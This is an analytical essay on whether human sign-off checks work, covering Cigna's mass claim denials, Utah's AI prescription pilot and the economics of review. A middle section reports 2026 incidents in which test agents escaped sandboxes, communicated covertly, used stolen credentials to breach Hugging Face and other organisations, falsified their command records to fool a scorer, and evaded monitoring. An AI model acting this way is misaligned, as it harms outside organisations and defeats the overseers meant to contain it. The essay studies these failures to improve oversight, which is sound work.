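Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 of the claims.

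A proper check would have taken far longer. In a 2024 follow-up republished by PNHP, a physicians' organisation, ProPublica reported that Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for each request to approve treatment in advance. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues objecting that four minutes was too short to do those cases well. Even at that pace, 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, the work of nearly 60 full-time doctors over the two months.

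Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It told Becker's (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*) that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. That last point is fair, though the patient may still have to pay.

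The rest of Cigna's reply is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that they used PxDx for quick refusals. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. But the records don't show how many refusals were wrong. Some of the claims may well have been for unnecessary tests, and refusing those could have been correct even if the doctor signed hastily.

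Appeals could have corrected wrong refusals, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Across American insurers, patients appealed fewer than 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals in 2021, according to federal data reported by PBS. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. A right to human review on request, like the one in Article 22, depends on people being this persistent.

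Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told The Hospitalist that they would probably find it hard to win, but that Cigna would face enormous pressure to settle if the court let them sue as a class. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue. He reasoned that the plan promised a decision by a medical director, which was hard to reconcile with a decision by an algorithm. No final judgment seems to have followed, so it remains unsettled whether a batch signature counts as a review.

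California has tightened the duty through Senate Bill 1120, which has been in force since January 2025 and forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed clinician with the relevant expertise may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve a claim by itself, so clinicians need to review only the decisions that could hurt the patient and don't spend time on routine approvals.

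The bill is harder to satisfy with a signature alone than a general duty to "review", because a doctor who hasn't opened the file can't have considered the patient's history. But it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to measure how many wrongful refusals their doctors catch. State insurance law generally doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because a federal law governs those plans.

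### Utah's temporary check on prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began an experiment in which AI renews prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs it under an agreement that suspends certain state licensing rules for a year. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't provide for AI prescribing either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene.

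A patient proves her identity and chooses a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health, then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The doctor's check is supposed to shrink. The contract has three phases, as Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, summarises it:

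| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 250 | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | the next 1,000 | every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | the rest of the contract period | decisions in a monthly review |

Other accounts differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic requires review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be stricter than 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second phase. If the first phase covered only 250 patients overall, with one renewal each, doctors would check an average of little more than one renewal for each of the 190 drugs, and some drugs might reach the second phase without a doctor having checked any.

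The state published results from the first five months in May. They are percentages, which come to roughly this for every 1,000 requests:

| What the AI did | What the first doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| recommended renewal | agreed | 655 |
| recommended renewal | wanted more information | 65 |
| passed the case to a doctor | agreed | 193 |
| passed the case to a doctor | found the AI too cautious | 87 |

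The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually found the renewal acceptable, which raised the share approved by at least one doctor to 97%. This second review could only raise the AI's score. There is no reported second opinion on the 655 renewals the first doctor accepted, and a second doctor might not have approved some of them.

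The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Still, they hesitated on 9% of the renewals, so they evidently weren't approving everything automatically. Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, sets a higher standard. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would fall short on either count, if the two agreements measure the same thing.

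About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had given the office its own analyses of cases where the AI and the doctors disagreed, which rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Because a doctor had approved every renewal, the record can't show how safe the AI would have been alone. Even 250 reviews without a serious error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.5%.

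The check has so far lasted longer than one might expect from the contract. A doctor still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it started, and called for its suspension in April. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, which was true at the time but doesn't answer the objection to the later phases. The state kept the programme and removed two drugs from the list.

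Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, raises two other problems in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, and a vendor may be able to change its system considerably after launch with less scrutiny than the system first received. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers both concerns. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

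Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber in the later phases, when the AI decides independently. A patient could then hold a prescription in the name of a doctor who had never seen her case. At Cigna, the doctor named on the letter had at least clicked to sign off.

Utah is removing its approval step more openly than most users of coding agents remove theirs. The state has published the stages, collects data at each one and can change the terms. Its newer agreements are also more careful. Nolla Health, whose AI has prescribed acne creams and gels since October, met the licensing board before it started, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 weekly afterwards, then at least 10% once a month. Two other new pilots need written approval from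 regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). That makes someone responsible for the decision to relax the check, which might otherwise happen automatically after a set number of patients.

### The case against oversight rules, and for keeping them

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks that many oversight rules make matters worse, though the law professor Frank Pasquale and others had long asked for human control over such systems. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. He also argues that an overseer who doesn't correct the algorithm still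 makes it look safe, so a government can adopt a flawed system that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. The agency and the vendor can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Green and Kak (2021) add in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* that organisations often install algorithms to make up for human failings, then ask humans to make up for the failings of the algorithms.

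Green's survey doesn't cover private insurers like Cigna, but the Cigna case fits his second objection well, because more patients might have complained if they had received a bare computer printout instead of a letter signed by a doctor. The experiments only partly support his first objection. Clinicians and recruiters followed bad advice far too often, but not every time, and Utah's doctors questioned about one renewal in eleven.

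Green would put the main check before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The licensing board in Utah raised a similar concern about timing when it complained that experts saw the plan only after it was under way. Review before adoption would not help a patient whose unusual circumstances nobody had foreseen, so it seems better as an addition to case-by-case review than as a replacement.

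Requiring a reviewer to actually read each case can also protect patients even if reviewers catch few errors, because it makes mass refusals expensive. Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without question because a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, more than the claim was worth. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a doctor had had to read each file, the review could have cost more than it saved, and Cigna would have had little reason to refuse those claims.

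A duty to have a person sign off also gives the people affected something to enforce. The patients suing Cigna can point to a promise that a medical director would decide, and OQ could challenge her score because the law treats automated decisions differently. Without such rules, a company could refuse 300,000 claims without anyone signing off, and leave no record of how long anyone spent on them.

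A law requiring human sign-off ensures real review only if someone tests the reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. Cigna would have passed a checklist, because it had qualified doctors and a signature on every refusal. An experiment could have added a hundred plainly justified claims to the batches and counted how many the doctors approved. Neither Article 14 nor SB 1120 requires such a test, and Utah's figures measure how often the AI agrees with the doctors, not how often the doctors notice its mistakes.

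## Agents that reached outside systems without permission in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI believed the test environment was closed, but the agents got out of it while trying to pass the test. Nobody had given them access to Hugging Face or meant them to reach the internet freely. No person had to approve any of their actions, whereas at the health insurer Cigna, a doctor at least had to click before a refusal went out.

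### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", which proves that it succeeded. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company ran the test in sandboxes and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous security work, to measure the most its models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

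Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for other ways to pass.

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

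The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they expected a second check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but joined in anyway. As with the code freeze at Replit, nothing in the software enforced the instruction. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's live system to having administrator-level access to several groups of its computers.

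### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier:

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| late May | an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | similar behaviour continued in June |
| 27 June | a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
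| 5 July | after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service | OpenAI shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI approved a restart of the tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion | it cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | a new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

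OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it ended. Hugging Face had noticed the attack sooner. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts first flagged the intrusion.

The human checkpoints at OpenAI were decisions about whole test runs. On 27 June, the on-call staff could have stopped a run, and they already knew that its agents were using an improvised message board. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July could have waited. By then OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood what the communication between agents meant. Agents reached the internet again by a different route within about a day.

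Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. But stopping the run in June might only have delayed the problem unless someone had also asked why agents with separate tasks were talking to one another.

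If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers. Oktenli wanted the same change in weapon systems, so that hesitation would lead to a stop.

### No approver for the agents' actions

During the test, agents could run commands without approval from a person or an automated reviewer. OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain whatever they did. This is a reasonable way to run thousands of tests, as long as the agents can't reach systems outside the sandbox.

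OpenAI already had an automated reviewer, the Auto-review feature in Codex, but hadn't applied it to these tests. After the incident, OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI sells the product. The agents had also been working without a reviewer, so their records can't show how they would have responded to a refusal.

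METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. A reviewing agent suggested this was less worrying because the other agents on the message board had approved it. Claude Code's reviewer made a similar mistake when it recognised a danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

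A human reviewer could also have seen a false record. METR found that about 7% of the agents had made their records show one command while a different one ran. All the cases it found were small tests meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Even so, the software that ties an approval to a command has to be somewhere the agent can't alter.

### An approver whom the agents went around

Dataset owners on Hugging Face can require people to request access. Some of the agents sent requests, and METR reports that a few were granted while others went unanswered. Other agents used credentials belonging to other people or to Hugging Face itself to get private data.

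The agents that broke in never asked for permission, so an owner who handled requests more carefully would not have stopped them. An owner who ignored a request may have thought that this kept the data private. The remedy is to protect the credentials and the data, as with the administrator's password in the records example.

### People who learned only afterwards

Anthropic found similar behaviour when it reviewed its past tests. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Nobody knew about these actions while the tests were running, so nobody could refuse them. But the tests were misconfigured,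 and a second person checking the set-up before the first run might have prevented the breaches.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website. The site was the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A rule that agents must ask before sending anything to a new website could have exposed this early, but only if the person reviewing the request recognised the address and knew that the task didn't require it.

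By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a November lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### How many people it would take to approve everything

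The number of reviewers on duty at any moment is roughly:

`reviewers = agents × actions per agent per minute × minutes per review`

The table is based on the assumptions that all the agents are active at once and that each review takes thirty seconds, which is optimistic for a command written by a computer security expert. How often the agents act is a guess, so the table shows several rates.

| Agents | Actions by each agent | Reviewers on duty | Staff for three eight-hour shifts |
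|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | one every ten minutes | 60 | 180 |
| 1,200 | one a minute | 600 | 1,800 |
| 1,200 | six a minute | 3,600 | 10,800 |
| 20,000 | one a minute | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The last row matters because nobody knew beforehand which 1,200 agents would find the message board, so OpenAI would have had to review all of the tens of thousands it launched. If agents paused to wait for an answer, they would act less often. In the second row, 400 reviewers would then be enough, but the tests would take 50% longer.

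The length of the records suggests a similar number. METR says they often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each of the 1,200 agents produced three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 180,000 hours to read it all. That is about 90 years of full-time work, or five days of reading around the clock for 1,500 people. METR's three investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI models, which used about $400,000 of computing credits and still made errors.

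Reviewing only the actions that affected Hugging Face would have been much easier. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. At thirty seconds each, reviewing them would have taken about 147 hours, so two reviewers on duty at all times could have handled the average load. But someone would have had to pick out these actions from all the others, and OpenAI didn't know its agents could reach Hugging Face.

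Reviewers would also have had to be almost perfect to keep every agent offline. Suppose 700 agents each ask once for permission to go online, and reviewers refuse 99% of the requests. The chance that they refuse all 700 is 0.99 to the power of 700, or less than one in a thousand. One mistaken approval could be enough, because the agents shared what they found. This calculation assumes the decisions are independent, but in practice a reviewer who saw the same strange request twenty times would probably stop the whole test, which may be the most useful thing a person could do.

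### Stopping a training run or a release

After the attack, the companies put more weight on decisions about whole models. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI says the pause didn't halt all research.

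OpenAI also planned to give only a small group of testers the full cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This limit makes deliberate misuse harder, but a trusted tester's agent can still do more than the tester intended.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is a strong example of a checkpoint before release, because OpenAI acted on the kind of behaviour that had led to the July attack before customers could connect the model to their own systems.

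However, a checkpoint before release would not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, and the attack happened during the testing that is supposed to inform release decisions. To prevent it, someone would have had to intervene during training or before the tests.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, one of the most capable models. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of a particular system are acceptable. Safety cases are used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case for a training run might have to show that the agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff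 could stop the run in time.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, so it wants to require something less demanding for now. Who judges the documents also matters. OpenAI's August report describes an internal group of safety leaders that advises management and a board committee that oversees its safety practices. If the same arrangement applies here, the company would be approving its own training runs, under pressure from competitors that may not be pausing theirs.

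### The restart in October

OpenAI's most capable models were already on hold again when it published that proposal. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, three days after the proposal. The main new condition, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls building "an offline world", is that the training environments have no live internet access.

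Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI fixed what they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The statement does not rule out routes that take more effort.

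On 22 October, two outside testers, METR and Redwood Research, reported that they had also found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the testers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the testers hadn't verified this.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's controls from training to release. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that these include a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company acknowledges that its safety-case process slows releases.

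The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and they then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If all of this works, OpenAI would stop the agents about an hour after detection. An hour is far too slow for a trading program like Knight's, but in July the agents took nearly 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI developed that monitoring after learning what to look for.

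The ban on live internet access applies to training. Once OpenAI starts using a model internally, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to unreleased models, training data and staff, and will publish reports. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can tell the public that a training run looks unsafe, but OpenAI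 does not need their approval to continue it.

OpenAI has also resumed releasing new models. Zvi's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among them, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed the series without ending it.

### Bad tests or agents that find a way out

One reading of these incidents is that the companies ran bad tests. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, let them share a service and a login, switched off safeguards and didn't act on early warnings. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and so was the network in September. All of these mistakes can be fixed in ordinary ways. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use.

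The other reading is that capable agents will find routes that nobody thought to close. OpenAI repaired its shared service on 6 July, but agents found another way out within days. A model got online in September even though OpenAI had tightened security in August. The behaviour had also grown during training, because agents that broke the rules sometimes solved their tasks and were rewarded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as intended) as of security. One of the METR report's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major and possibly final warning shot.

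The September incident fits both readings because the cause was a simple configuration error, and the model still found it after two months of repairs. The break-out exercise before the October restart is limited evidence for the second reading because OpenAI had told those agents to escape. Their success shows that they can escape, but not how often an agent would try to during an ordinary task.

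A count of unprompted escape attempts over several months of normal training would help show whether better engineering is enough to prevent escapes. If it is, successful escapes should become very rare even as models improve; otherwise, agents should keep reaching places that the previous repairs didn't cover. METR is due to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and could publish such a count if OpenAI gives it the data.

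## When a checkpoint holds, and whether requiring one changes the outcome

People could have stopped both the Patriot shot that killed two British airmen in 2003 and the OpenAI test runs whose agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, while OpenAI's staff had about two weeks after the first alert. Giving someone the power to refuse is evidently not enough, and extra time doesn't always help.

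### Seven conditions

The cases suggest seven conditions for a checkpoint to hold. Three determine whether an action can happen without approval: every way to cause the effect goes through the checkpoint, no reply counts as a refusal, and the approval covers only the exact action. Another three affect whether the reviewer recognises a harmful action: she learns what the action really is from a source other than the system that proposed it, she gets few enough requests to read each one, and she has time to decide. The seventh affects how long the checkpoint lasts: whoever can remove it also bears the harm if something goes wrong.

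| Checkpoint | Every route | Silence means no | Independent view | Exact action | Few enough | Time to decide | Remover bears harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's original command prompts | partly | yes | partly | yes | no | yes | partly |
| European payment codes | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Automatic limits on US share orders | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, for a program | yes, for a program | partly |
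| Patriot crew and the Tornado | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cigna's refusals of claims | yes | yes | no | partly | no | yes | no |
| Utah's prescription renewals, first phase | yes | yes | unclear | yes | yes | yes | no |
| OpenAI's decisions about test runs | no | no | partly | no | yes | yes | partly |

None of these cases tests one condition by itself, so the entries are judgements. The row on share orders describes the limits that US law requires, which Knight Capital partly lacked. Karnofsky's advice-only machine is left out because nobody built it as he proposed.

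No checkpoint with a person in it clearly meets all seven conditions. Meeting most of them doesn't guarantee safety, since the Patriot crew's checkpoint met four and still failed.

A checkpoint needs to cover every route to an action. Some of the agents that reached private data on Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so the data's owners were never asked for permission. Automated checks can have similar gaps. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a rule that lets an agent act only if every mandatory check passes. In one test, an AI model from another company wrote 124 artificial cases without knowing how the rule worked. The rule let through 35 of the 79 actions with a planted fault. The rule worked as designed, but none of its checks looked for those faults.

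**The action doesn't go ahead without an answer.** A bank doesn't pay if the customer never answers, whereas Patriot's automatic mode fires unless the crew intervenes. Zabolotnii extends the bank's rule to reviewers who are too busy to answer. Under this design, assigning a reviewer counts as oversight only if a qualified person can respond before the deadline, given the current queue. Otherwise, the action waits or stops. For example, a medication order would stay a draft if no clinician were free to check it.

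**Exact action.** In the Deng audit, a bank transfer went ahead with the approved amount and payee even though the customer's balance had fallen too low since the approval. Zabolotnii would cancel an approval if anything in the record the reviewer saw had changed, including the input, the output, the rules and the surrounding facts. That would have stopped the transfer if the record included the balance. But facts change constantly in a busy system, and each cancelled approval gives reviewers another request to read, so someone has to decide which changes should cancel an approval.

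**Independent view.** The Patriot crew had almost nothing to check the computer's symbol against. A customer approving a payment is better off because her bank shows her the amount and the payee, though it can't show her that a caller is lying. Before an agent deletes records, an independent view would be a count of the affected rows taken from the database, not from the agent's description.

**A checkpoint works better when each reviewer gets fewer requests.** Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hiring more reviewers can help by spreading out the requests.

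Adding reviewers doesn't help when there is too little time to decide, as at Knight Capital, which lost an average of $170,000 a second. Cigna, by contrast, could have held its claims until a doctor opened the file.

**The party that removes a checkpoint does not always bear the resulting harm.** Knight's own money was at risk when its controls failed. Cigna saved money by speeding up its reviews, but any wrongful refusals harmed patients. In Utah, the state and the company decide when doctors stop approving renewals in advance, but a wrong renewal would put patients at risk.

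### What a check is worth to a firm

A simple model shows why this last condition matters so much. A firm gains from keeping a check if:

`p × c × L > r + w`

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, c is the catch rate, L is the loss the firm would bear, r is the reviewer's cost per action, and w is the cost of waiting for an answer.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and would cost the firm $10,000. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends 30 seconds on each request, so r is $0.50. Nothing else has to wait, so w is zero. With a catch rate of 17%, each review saves $1.70 on average. If fatigue lowers the catch rate to 5%, each review saves only the $0.50 it costs, and the checkpoint has no net benefit.

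| Situation | p | c | L | Saved per review | Cost per review | Worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | $10,000 | $1.70 | $0.50 | yes |
| Tired reviewer | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 | break-even |
| Errors ten times rarer | 1 in 10,000 | 17% | $10,000 | $0.17 | $0.50 | no |
| Rarer errors, loss 100 times larger | 1 in 10,000 | 17% | $1,000,000 | $17.00 | $0.50 | yes |
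| Firm bears a tenth of the loss | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | $1,000 | $0.17 | $0.50 | no |
| A colleague on the same pay waits five minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | $10,000 | $1.70 | $5.50 | no |

Review becomes less necessary as an agent gets more reliable, and more necessary as the possible losses grow. Both often happen together, because firms give bigger jobs to agents that have done well on small ones. It may then make sense to stop reviewing the small jobs and keep reviewing the big ones.

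The model also shows how a firm can drop a check too early without miscalculating. L counts only what the firm pays. Suppose a harmful action does $10,000 of damage, but customers bear half of it. The firm gains from dropping the check once fewer than one action in 1,700 is harmful. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would keep the check until the rate fell to one in 3,400. Between those two rates, a review saves more than it costs on average, but part of the saving goes to other people. If the rate halved every year, the firm would drop the check a year too early.

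Making the firm liable for all the damage would close this gap without a law prescribing a particular checkpoint. The firm might choose an automated reviewer or narrower permissions if they prevented more harm for the money. But a firm can't lose more than it owns. If a small firm's agent could do $1 billion of damage, any damage beyond the value of the firm's assets wouldn't increase L.

If a firm already has an automated reviewer, c should count only the harmful actions that a person would catch and the program would miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught six such commands out of 1,053, about 0.6%. At the starting point in the table, human review would then save less than six cents per action. The loss would have to reach about $88,000 before a 30-second review saved as much as it cost. These figures apply to a person who sees every prompt. Someone who sees only the doubtful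 ones may catch more harmful actions and would cost the firm much less.

The model leaves out the losses from refusing harmless actions, which can be large if a reviewer is nervous. It also leaves out some benefits of review. For example, a patient who challenges a refusal may benefit from a record of who made the decision, even if the reviewer rarely catches mistakes.

### How large the costs can be

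Reviewers can cost more than the AI. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and the model's tokens for 20–25%. Halving human oversight would therefore cut variable costs by 35–37.5%, compared with 10–12.5% from halving the price of tokens, so a manager looking for savings will look at the reviewers first.

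These estimates come from McKinsey's own analysis, for which it publishes no method or sample. They exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and cover only one type of work. McKinsey notes that tokens cost much more in tasks such as writing code. In a separate example, opening a bank account, it expects people to review 10–20% of the agents' runs and says the total cost per customer can still fall from about $50–150 to about $10–30. An agent can therefore save the bank money even when human review is its largest variable cost.

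McKinsey advises firms to redesign their work so that fewer cases need human attention, and to simplify costly reviews. The value of this advice depends on what the reviews catch. If a budget lists the hours spent on oversight but not the harm it prevents, a firm can't use it to tell a useful check from a useless one.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, makes a similar point in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times. Pan wants banks to find out where human review catches serious problems or changes what an agent does, and where it only adds delay. A bank might still keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, but it should be able to say which risk the checkpoint controls.

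### What an economy would give up

Restricting AI to advice would have a much larger cost if it slowed research and production everywhere. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can also do the work themselves, and firms can create more of them by buying computing power. Slightly simplified, output in both worlds is:

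`Y = K^α × [A × (H + ωN)]^(1 − α)`

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of ω people, and α, set at 0.35, is capital's share of output. In Tool World, ωN is zero because no agent works independently, so the size of the human population limits growth. Agent World doesn't have this limit, and its agents also join the research workforce that raises A.

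Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions. Annual growth averaged 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large, but a few simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. The median growth gap was 2.6 percentage points, which compounds to an economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations.

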